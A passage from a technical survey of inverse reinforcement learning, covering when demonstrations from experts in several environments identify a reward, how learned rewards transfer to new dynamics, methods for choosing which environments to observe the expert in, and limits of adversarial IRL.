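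A more modest goal is to learn enough about the reward to act optimally in a third environment. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits both experts produces an optimal policy there. They prove that this happens exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. Equivalently, adding the third environment raises the rank of the matrix by exactly $|\mathcal{S}|$. In the two-action example, the original and swapped environments generalise to any environment in which S is never revisited, because the unknown bonus doesn't matter there. Adding such an environment raises the rank from 4 to 7.

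Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The state includes the wind direction, so the reward cannot be fully identified. The experts faced different wind patterns. After four experts, adding more gave no further information, and a policy trained on the learned reward under an unseen wind pattern matched the policy for the true reward. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow.

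The other test used a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, identification requires a rank of 799, but two environments with different levels of fluctuation gave a rank of only 552. The condition for generalising to a third, much more volatile environment still held. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment) also made it possible to identify the reward exactly. That assumption leaves three unknown weights instead of a separate reward for each of the 8,000 pairs of state and action.

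In the wind and investment tests, the new environment differs from the old ones only in how the wind or productivity behaves. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) covers the case where any transition probability may change. It considers all dynamics in a neighbourhood of the training dynamics, combined with all possible limits on the costs. However small the neighbourhood, exact transfer to this whole set is possible if and only if the demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant.

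The "if" part holds because adding a constant to the reward never changes the best policy. The "only if" part holds because the neighbourhood contains two transition laws such that only the true reward, up to a constant, gives the right policy under both. So one expert is never enough for exact transfer to the whole set if the learner allows every possible reward function.

The 2023 paper also shows that safety limits can leave more of the reward undetermined than shaping does. Suppose an expert at temperature 1 has two actions, A and B, and B is worth 2 points more. The expert would choose B 88% of the time, but a safety limit caps this at 75%. It would also choose B 75% of the time if B were worth 10 points more than A. A learner that knows about the limit can conclude only that B is worth at least 1.1 points more, while one that ignores it would estimate the difference at 1.1 points.

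### Why passing the rank test is not enough

The rank test assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and the experts' policies exactly. Rolland and colleagues relax the first assumption. A tiny error in the estimated dynamics can change the matrix's rank, so they check its second smallest singular value, which measures how close the rank is to dropping below the required level. If this value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|\mathcal{A}|}$ times the larger discount factor, the true dynamics also pass the test. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each action's transition table.

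With finite data, the experts' policies are uncertain, so a learner can find only a reward under which the experts appear nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore call a learned reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics if its suboptimality is at most $\varepsilon$ under each of them. The value used to measure suboptimality includes the bonus for randomness.

They then construct an example that passes the rank test but yields a learned reward that transfers badly. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$.

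The reversed reward $-r$ penalises state 1. In the first environment the actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random under either reward. In the second, with $\beta=0.01$, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time under $r$ and would take it about 50.2% of the time under $-r$. Telling the two rewards apart reliably would take more than 100,000 observed choices in state 0, even though the rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero.

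The mistake becomes expensive in a third environment, where the agent can never leave state 1 and one of the actions in state 0 leads there. Under the true reward, a noisy agent in state 0 moves to state 1 with probability 79% at each step. Under the reversed reward, it moves with probability 4%. This costs about 9.6 points when the agent starts in state 0 and nothing when it starts in state 1. Both starts are equally likely, so the average loss is about 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (Their printed formula for the third environment puts the choice in state 1, but the figure matches a choice in state 0.)

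### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how differently two environments constrain the reward. Each reward function is a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. The rewards that fit one expert perfectly form a flat sheet through the true reward, and limited data thicken each sheet into a slab. Two slabs that cross at a wide angle overlap only near the true reward, but if they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and thin. In the example, it stretches from $r$ to $-r$.

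Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to flat spaces of any dimension. For the spaces of shaping terms $\mathcal{U}_0$ and $\mathcal{U}_1$, the $i$-th principal angle $\theta_i$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{v\in\,\mathcal{U}_0,\;w\in\,\mathcal{U}_1}\langle v,w\rangle,$$

where $v$ and $w$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to the vectors chosen for the earlier angles. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle measures how close the spaces come to sharing anything else, and it is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives all the angles.

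In the two-state example, the second angle shrinks towards zero with $\beta$. The agent has almost no influence over where it goes in either environment, so their shaping spaces nearly coincide, even though one environment usually leads to state 0 and the other to state 1. Choosing environments that look different is therefore not enough to reveal the reward.

For two experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the following guarantee. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to all possible dynamics, with

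$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the experts' noise, the size of the environment and the range of allowed rewards. The proof has three steps:

1. Near-optimality places the learned reward within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ of the true one in each environment, if one ignores differences due to shaping.
2. Trigonometry then bounds the distance between the two rewards, ignoring only a constant, by that number divided by $\sin(\theta_2/2)$.
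3. The loss in any new environment is at most the square of this distance divided by $2\eta$.

As $\theta_2$ shrinks from 90 to 10 degrees, $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ grows from 2 to about 132. With more than two experts, the same guarantee applies to the pair with the largest second angle, although this ignores what the other experts add.

A single expert can still support approximate transfer to similar dynamics. The bound is

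$$\varepsilon_P=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\right\},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed rewards and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the training dynamics $P_0$ and the new dynamics $P$. This does not contradict the 2023 theorem, which rules out exact transfer. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second, which grows with the difference between the environments.

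Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the sine of the largest angle by $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/|\mathcal{A}|}$ times the spectral norm of the change in the dynamics. With 100 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 45. If the norm is larger than about 0.022, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, though the angle itself may still be small.

### How many demonstrations this takes

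Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm finds a reward that fits several experts, starting from an arbitrary guess. In each round, it computes a nearly optimal policy for the current reward in every environment and compares how often the policies and the experts visit each state and action. It then raises the reward for states and actions that the experts visit more often than the policies do, and lowers it for those they visit less often. After the last round, it returns the average of the rewards from all rounds.

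With $K$ experts, a sufficient number of demonstrations from each is

$$N=\frac{128\,K\,\log(6|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{\hat\varepsilon^{2}}$$

for a success probability of at least $1-\delta$, if the absolute values of the rewards sum to at most 1. For two experts on a grid with 36 cells and 4 actions, with $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 250,000 demonstrations each. Reducing $\hat\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take 100 times as many.

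Even a very small $\hat\varepsilon$ may not guarantee a small loss after transfer. For the usual noisy expert, the ratio $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ in the guarantee contains the factors $|\mathcal{A}|^{2+H}$ and $e^{2RH/\tau}$, where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ and $R$ is the largest possible reward. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $R=\tau=1$, the product of these two factors is about $2\times10^{12}$. The second factor grows quickly as the temperature $\tau$ falls, because the expert then makes fewer revealing mistakes. A noise model based on Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential factors. The authors stress that these bounds are worst-case and that they don't know how far the constants can be improved.

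Their experiments support the role of the angle but required a lot of data. They used a six-by-six grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle. For each wind strength, they drew ten random reward functions and collected between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps from each expert. They then tested the learned rewards under a south wind and on a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before. Larger angles gave rewards closer to the true ones and better transfer in both tests, especially the second. With small angles, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's starting point. They attribute the need for so much data to overfitting and suggest describing the reward with fewer parameters.

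Villin and colleagues make this assumption in their November 2026 paper, which treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. By also choosing which dynamics to show the expert, they get a transfer error that falls roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ rounds of demonstrations, however many environments are available. Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound, the error falls only as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as much data. For dynamics outside the available set, Villin and colleagues' guarantee includes a bias that more demonstrations can't remove.

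More data also can't correct a wrong model of the expert. If each expert's performance differs from the model's prediction by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ under some allowed reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee holds with $\hat\varepsilon+2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ in place of $\hat\varepsilon$. The large constants and the division by $\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ also apply to the modelling error.

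### Learning the reward and the new policy together

When the environment where the reward will be used is known in advance, a learner can take it into account while estimating the reward. The coupled method of Hao and colleagues does this by solving for the reward and the new policy together, instead of learning the reward first. Both the coupled method and the reward-first approach pick one reward using an anchor, which is an assumption about the reward of one action in each state. In their medical experiment, that action is giving no treatment.

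Two equations then determine the answer. The source equation uses the demonstrations to find a table of values $q_1$. If the anchor action has reward zero, the reward of any other action is its entry in $q_1$ minus the anchor's entry in the same state. The target equation sets the value $q_2$ of each action in the new environment to this reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The residuals $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the amounts by which an estimate fails to satisfy the source and target equations. If $b_1$ is not zero, the reward-first procedure carries that error into its plan.

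The coupled method searches for $q_1$ and $q_2$ together, while a set of test functions searches for places where the residuals are large. This contest is why Hao and colleagues call the method minimax. Near the solution, it amounts to using a corrected target residual:

$$\tilde b_2=b_2+(I-\Pi)(I-\gamma_1P_1^{\mu})^{-1}\,b_1.$$

Here $P_1^{\mu}$ describes the source environment when the agent's next action is the anchor action, $\gamma_1$ is the source discount factor, and $I-\Pi$ subtracts the anchor action's entry in each state. The expression $(I-\gamma_1P_1^{\mu})^{-1}b_1$ equals the difference between the correct $q_1$ and the estimated one. Adding it to the target equation therefore cancels the error in the estimated reward.

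This cancellation is exact only if the learner knows the source dynamics. In practice it has to estimate them, and the estimation error affects both methods. If the reward-first procedure solved its source equation exactly, it would have the same leading errors as the coupled method. Hao and colleagues also caution that the coupled method solves a larger estimation problem and is not guaranteed to perform better on every finite dataset.

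They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The target environment differed in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the target environment. The table gives average results at a target temperature of 0.05.

| | Reward first | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in action values $q_2$ | 5.413 | 3.173 |
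| Squared error in state values | 83.38 | 6.739 |
| Loss of the resulting policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The coupled method reduced the error in state values by 92%, but the policy's loss fell by only about 2%. A policy depends on the differences between the values of actions in the same state, so it can be good even when the values are far off. The coupled method would therefore help more with predicting how well a treatment policy will work than with choosing the treatment.

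In the two-action example, a false anchor can lead the learner to the harmful shaped reward. Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that staying in X gives 1 point per step, and correctly assumes that R in S and staying in Y give nothing. Whichever method it uses, it must then assign −8 to L to explain the expert's choices in the original environment.

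## Which environments should the expert be observed in?

A designer can use the rank test to check whether a given pair of environments is enough to determine the reward. But the test is little help in choosing among a hundred candidate environments when the expert has time for only twenty demonstrations. Several algorithms therefore let the learner choose which environments to observe the expert in.

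### Designing environments freely

Amin and Singh first studied a learner that can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of $d$ states and then sees the full policy of a perfectly optimal expert. Rewards depend only on the state. Their algorithm finds every state's reward to within $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, after on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ experiments.

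The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states and builds an environment where, in each state, the agent can stay or move to the other state in the pair. An expert who stays in a state likes it at least as much as the other. Each experiment compares every pair and halves the number of candidates, so the learner needs about $\log_2 d$ experiments to find the best state and about $\log_2 d$ more to find the worst.

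In the second stage, the learner offers the expert a gamble in every remaining state. The expert can either stay in the current state or take an action that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$, and then remain there forever. If the expert accepts the gamble at $\alpha=0.3$, the reward of the current state is at most 0.7. The learner adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each state and halves the uncertainty about every reward with each experiment. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, both stages together take about 20 experiments.

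Real buildings don't allow such freedom, and Amin and Singh call it unrealistic. Their second algorithm picks from a fixed menu of environments. For each one, the learner computes the minimum share of the feasible reward set that the next observation would eliminate, whatever the expert does, and it picks the environment with the largest minimum. An experiment never eliminates more when it comes later in the sequence, and these diminishing returns make the greedy choice nearly optimal. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a given reduction with $n$ experiments, the greedy one comes within $\epsilon$ of it with $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$, where $V$ is the initial volume of the feasible set. When $\epsilon$ is 1% of $V$, the greedy strategy needs about 4.6 times as many experiments.

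An approximate version was tested on mazes of 10 by 10 cells, where the learner could only choose the walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27 for the greedy learner and 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The greedy learner reached 0.97 after 16 mazes, although it chose each maze from ten random candidates. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5.

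### Known tasks with an unknown shared part

A person who asks for help usually states the errand and leaves the standards unstated. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in task $t$ as

$$Y_t=\theta_\star+R_t,$$

where the agent knows the task reward $R_t$ but not $\theta_\star$, which stands for the person's safety concerns and general preferences and is the same in every task. For a self-driving car, $R_t$ might reward parking in a space, while $\theta_\star$ covers the courtesy of not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The shared part is still a reward, so this problem differs from learning a shared constraint.

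In each task the agent proposes a policy. If the policy's value is more than $\epsilon$ below the best possible, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. They measure success by the number of these surprises.

An agent that can choose its own tasks can learn $\theta_\star$ to accuracy $\epsilon$ from on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations, however many states there are. It uses one environment throughout, where the expert can either stay in the current state or leave for a reference state with reward zero. The agent sets the task reward $R_t(s)$ and observes whether the expert stays. If the expert stays when $R_t(s)=-0.4$, then $\theta_\star(s)$ is at least 0.4. The agent uses these observations to run a binary search on all states in parallel. When the shared rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. Each demonstration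 has to show what the expert does from every starting state, which is far more than one recorded run shows.

Usually the world sets the tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also allow an adversary to choose them, and they bound the number of surprises with a method from linear programming. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every candidate for $\theta_\star$ and acts as if the centre were the truth. After a surprise, it knows that the demonstrated policy is better than its own by more than $\epsilon$ under the true reward, but no better under the centre. This places $\theta_\star$ on one side of a cut through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, which shrinks the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. Since no cut removes candidates very close to $\theta_\star$, the shrinking has to stop, and the total number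 of surprises is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of unknown reward parameters. For $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 1,065. No algorithm can guarantee a worst-case bound below the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, because an adversary can keep testing each parameter at the value where the agent has an even chance of being wrong.

An agent may stop surprising people without learning $\theta_\star$. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough for the agent to perform it correctly, and it learns nothing about other tasks. The bound also counts surprises without weighting them by severity. This matters most in the version of the method that works with single recorded runs, where the agent acts before the person corrects it, so one surprise could be a serious accident.

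### Looking for the environment where the estimate would do worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by how much the remaining uncertainty would cost. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, based on the demonstrations so far. For each available environment $T$, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss compared with an agent that knows the true reward, and it then shows the expert the environment where even this policy would lose the most:

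$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right].$$

Suppose the plate-carrying robot assigns equal probability to penalties of 5 and 50 for a broken plate. In the first home, crossing the rug is best under both penalties, so the expected loss is zero and a demonstration there would be useless. In the slippery home, the hall route is better at the average penalty of 27.5, scoring 6 points against 5.25 for the rug. If the penalty is 5, the rug is worth 7.5 and the robot loses 1.5 points by taking the hall, while if it is 50 the robot loses nothing. The expected loss is therefore 0.75, so the slippery home is the better place to observe the expert, whose route would show which penalty is correct.

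This criterion ignores uncertainty that never affects a decision. If the expected loss falls to zero in every candidate environment, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in all of them.

In a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava, the learner could move the other obstacles. After it saw two demonstrations in each of three mazes it chose, its reward estimate included all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze was fixed, it found only the nearest goal, because the expert never had a reason to visit the others.

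Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried a neural-network version on a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that run, hop or swim. They varied the walls, the gravity and the bodies' proportions. They gave every method 50 demonstrations and scored the results in ten environments that the expert had never acted in, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

| | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
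|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Observing the expert in several environments helped much more consistently than choosing those environments carefully. Careful choice beat random choice in the maze and for the swimmer, but random choice did slightly better on the other two. Copying the expert also transferred very well for the swimmer. The method takes a lot of computation because the number of planning runs grows with the square of the number of rounds.

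### Choosing by information gain

Villin and colleagues wanted a selection rule with a proven rate. Their learner can choose from a finite set of dynamics, and it requests $m$ demonstrations from a noisy expert in each of $n$ rounds. The reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The central quantity is a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$, the information that dynamics $P$ provide. For a change of the reward weights in direction $v$, the number $v^\top\mathcal{H}_P v$ measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in $P$ would respond. It is zero for potential shaping and for rewards in places the agent cannot reach. Adding up the matrices for all rounds so far gives the accumulated information $\mathcal{H}_k$. The information gain of $P$ is then

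$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top\mathcal{H}_P\,v}{v^\top\mathcal{H}_k\,v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that the menu can reveal. The gain is large if behaviour in $P$ depends heavily on some aspect of the reward that the demonstrations have barely touched.

The same number, $g_k(P)$, also bounds the loss after transfer. With high probability, the suboptimality in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)\,\beta_k^2$, where $\beta_k$ is the radius of a confidence region around the estimated reward and does not depend on $P$. The learner therefore requests the next demonstration in the environment with the largest $g_k(P)$, which is both potentially the most informative and the one where its current reward has the weakest guarantee.

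$\mathcal{H}_P$ depends on the true reward, which the learner does not know. The learner can substitute its estimate only when that estimate is already fairly close, so the method starts with a warm-up phase that cycles through the menu of dynamics. In the active phase, the learner re-estimates the reward after each round and picks the dynamics with the largest estimated gain.

If the warm-up takes up no more than half of the rounds and $m$ is not too large, the loss in every environment on the menu is at most on the order of

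$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ counts the independent directions of the reward that the menu can reveal, and $d_\star$ compares the noise in the demonstrations with the information they carry. The size of the menu affects only the length of the warm-up. For pure rotation, the corresponding guarantee has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, because a learner that rotates keeps returning to environments with nothing left to teach.

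For an environment outside the menu, the bound has a second term, of order $g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2$. The factor $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions in the reward weights that no environment on the menu reveals, and $B_\theta$ is the largest allowed size of those weights. Suppose one feature counts how often the robot startles a cat, and no home on the menu has a cat. The algorithm of Villin and colleagues starts with all weights at zero and moves them only in directions that the demonstrations inform, so in a home with a cat the robot would give this feature no weight. More demonstrations in the same homes would not show how much the expert minds, so only a different menu can fix this. As with the rank test, a designer who knows the target environment can check for such gaps before collecting demonstrations.

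A mistaken expert adds a third term that is proportional to the expert's own loss under the true reward, and more data cannot remove it. If the only problem is that the learner assumes the wrong temperature, this term grows at most with the square of the relative error in the temperature.

### Tests on unseen dynamics

Villin and colleagues generated menus of ten deterministic environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and used principal angles to control how much the environments differed. In evenly diverse menus, they aimed to make all pairs differ by similar amounts. In unevenly diverse menus, some environments were close to the rest and others were isolated. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method on 1,000 unseen environments with random dynamics. The table gives the worst loss over those environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. Robust imitation learns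 a single policy from several environments.

| | Evenly diverse menu | Unevenly diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
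| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Inverse reinforcement learning in one fixed environment transferred worse than plain copying on both kinds of menu. This contradicts the usual argument for learning a reward, at least when the expert acts in only one environment. The reward learner probably did worse because it plans from scratch in each new environment and acts on every error in its learned reward, whereas a cloned policy keeps some of the expert's habits.

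In the unevenly diverse set, even rotating through ten environments barely improved on copying the expert in one. Active selection reduced the loss by more than a third compared with rotation. It concentrated on the environments most similar to the others and on the most isolated one. In the evenly diverse set, it chose almost the same environments as rotation and got nearly the same results.

The second test used 100 mazes of 7 by 7 cells with the same three goals, where the agent earned a reward by waiting. Active selection without a warm-up reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. The two-phase method, for which the theorem holds, used rotation for the first third of its demonstrations and caught up only after about 60.

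The warm-up made results worse in both tests. It is included for the sake of the proof, which is very conservative. With the settings of these experiments (runs of 100 steps and a temperature of 0.05), the condition for ending the warm-up would take more than ten million rounds to meet, so the guarantee doesn't cover either variant at 100 rounds. The only evidence that active selection works at this scale is experimental. Choosing every environment in advance, without looking at any demonstrations, did fairly well on the random menus but worse than rotation in the mazes.

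About a third of the mazes had walls that cut off all the goals, and the active learner often chose these. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, a noisy expert wanders at random. The learner can then infer that all the reachable cells are worth the same, which would otherwise take many demonstrations to establish. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead say that unsolvable mazes yield "no information at all", and they count it as an advantage that their criterion tends to avoid them. Villin and colleagues are right under the noisy-expert model, but their inference requires the expert to keep behaving as the model predicts when no goal can be reached. A person in such a maze might stop, and the learner would then wrongly infer that the person liked that spot.

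### A teacher who knows the reward

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets a teacher who knows the true reward choose the environments, with the aim of conveying that reward with as little feedback as possible. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two runs, a correction of the robot's run or an emergency stop. The paper assumes the teacher makes no errors, so each piece of feedback implies that one run is at least as good as another. For a reward with weights $w$ on known features, this means $w\cdot\Delta\Phi\ge0$, where $\Delta\Phi$ is the first run's discounted feature totals minus the second's.

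Their proof that one environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback starts with every difference $\Delta\Phi$ possible between runs in that environment. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of these can produce, then some direction $u$ is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment but not to every difference in the second. Adding any multiple of $u$ to the true weights leaves every comparison in the first environment unchanged, but a large enough multiple reverses a comparison in the second. For example, no run can startle a cat in a home without one, so any weight on startling a cat is consistent with all possible feedback from such homes. The reversed comparison may be between two bad runs that no sensible robot would consider, so the theorem proves that the reward is ambiguous, but not that the robot will misbehave.

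Their teaching algorithm lists every distinct constraint that feedback in the training environments could supply. It then picks environments one at a time, always taking the one that offers the most constraints not yet covered, until the whole list is covered. It selects individual pieces of feedback within those environments by the same rule. Larian and colleagues compared this with feedback drawn at random from all the environments, on two sets of 50 small grid worlds, with a fifth of each set held back for testing. In the held-back worlds, the learned rewards caused no loss on the first set and close to zero loss on the second, which contained lava. The same amount of random feedback led to larger losses. The algorithm used only slightly fewer environments (an average of 5.5 against 7.1 for demonstrations in the lava worlds), so most of the benefit came from which environments and feedback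 it chose.

The best kind of feedback depends on the budget. A single demonstration implies that the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative in each state it visits, while a comparison supplies only one constraint. In a small example with two features, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards at every budget from 1 to 20 queries, although comparisons were almost as good by 15. With unlimited feedback, comparisons are the strongest of the four types, provided that the others do not already imply the same constraints. Comparisons can rank any two runs, including two poor ones or two with different starting points, whereas demonstrations only show that the best run is better than the rest. Emergency stops were the weakest at both extremes of the budget, since each one compares a run only with a halted version of itself.

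This teacher uses the true reward to work out which constraints hold, so a learner that doesn't know the reward cannot run the algorithm by itself. The results therefore show how much well-chosen feedback could achieve.

### What the selection methods take for granted

Apart from the simulated bodies and the continuous maze, all of these experiments used worlds with at most about a hundred states, where a computer can find the optimal policy exactly. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work and suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features. Their guarantees and those of Larian and colleagues require a reward that is linear in known features. A table with a separate number for every state and action meets this requirement but becomes unmanageable in a large world, and a short list of features can leave out something that matters.

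The learner also needs to know the dynamics of the candidate environments, or at least have simulators for them, to judge which would be informative. The methods assume the expert will perform in whichever environment the learner picks. Villin and colleagues have in mind laboratories and driving simulators, where changing the friction or the road conditions costs much less than the operator's time. Outside a simulator, this may be harder to arrange, because the most informative place to learn the penalty for a fall is often one where falls are likely.

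## Do rewards learned by neural networks survive a change of environment?

A walking robot has too many postures and speeds for a table of rewards, and its designers rarely know its exact dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL, a method for such cases. It trains neural networks for the reward and the policy, and it only needs to run the policy in the environment. By assuming that the true reward depends only on the state, they tried to learn a reward from a single training environment that would still work after the dynamics changed.

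### Training a reward against a discriminator

AIRL repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records what happens.
2. A network called the discriminator trains to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it outputs the probability that the step came from the expert, $D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)}$, where $f(s,a,s')$ is a trainable score.
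3. The policy trains on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi(a|s)$. It therefore maximises $f$ plus a bonus for randomness, like an entropy-regularised expert with temperature 1.

Ideally, training ends when the policy matches the expert and $D$ is one half everywhere, which means $f=\log\pi_E(a|s)$. This reward amounts to behaviour cloning, so an unrestricted discriminator can produce excellent imitation but a reward that doesn't transfer.

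Fu and colleagues' remedy was to split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping. They are meant to absorb the value of future states, so that $g$ contains only the reward. Only $g$ is then used in the new environment.

### When the split recovers the true reward

Suppose that every action has a certain outcome and the true reward is $r(s)$. The ideal score is then $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $V$ is the noisy expert's value function. If the trained score equals it for every possible step, then

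$$[g(s)-r(s)]-[h(s)-V(s)]=\gamma\,[V(s')-h(s')].$$

The left side depends only on $s$, so $V-h$ must be the same at every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. In that case $V-h$ is the same everywhere, and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

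An argument by Cao and colleagues shows why decomposability matters. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must step to a neighbouring square every turn, so it alternates between white and black squares. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 points to the reward on every white square and subtracting 10 on every black one doesn't change the ranking of policies, because the 9 points cancel against the discounted 10 on the next step. But in a new environment where the robot can stand still, the altered reward would make it wait on a white square forever. If it could already wait during training, all the squares would be linked and this ambiguity would disappear.

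Decomposability isn't enough to identify the reward when outcomes are random. Cao and colleagues give the example of an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice that could reveal its reward.

The split also works poorly when outcomes are random. After stepping onto the rug, the expert and the learner fall equally often, so the best discriminator's output doesn't depend on whether a fall happened. The score $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ meets this condition only if $h$ is the same for both outcomes.

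*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* lists four requirements for recovering the reward: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, transitions that connect the states and appear in the data, and training that reaches the exact optimum. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is not guaranteed in general to reach that optimum.

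*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing decomposability with the condition $\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|\mathcal{S}|-1$, where $P$ is the transition table under the expert's policy. This condition doesn't work, because $P$ averages over the expert's actions and so doesn't show whether those actions have different effects. For example, if there are two states and both actions lead to either state with equal probability, the condition holds but the expert's choices reveal nothing about the reward.

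A correct test must compare the actions. A state-only reward remains state-only after a shaping term is added only if, in each state, the term's potential has the same expected value after every available action. A noisy expert's behaviour therefore identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the dynamics pass the rank test that Rolland and colleagues give for experts who differ only in their discount factors.

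### Why a state-only reward cannot express the cost of an action

Suppose a robot can shut a door gently or slam it. Slamming lowers the expert's reward by 3 points, so the expert nearly always shuts the door gently. Under a reward $g(s)$ that depends only on the state, both actions have the value $g(\text{open})+\gamma V(\text{shut})$, so a robot that maximises this reward with some randomness in its choices slams the door half the time. The shaping term can't distinguish the actions either, because both start and end in the same states. The designer would have to include the sound of the slam in the state.

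If the two actions lead to different places, the learner can explain the expert's choice by giving the destinations different rewards. In the earlier two-action example, this made the learner choose the wrong action after the destinations were swapped.

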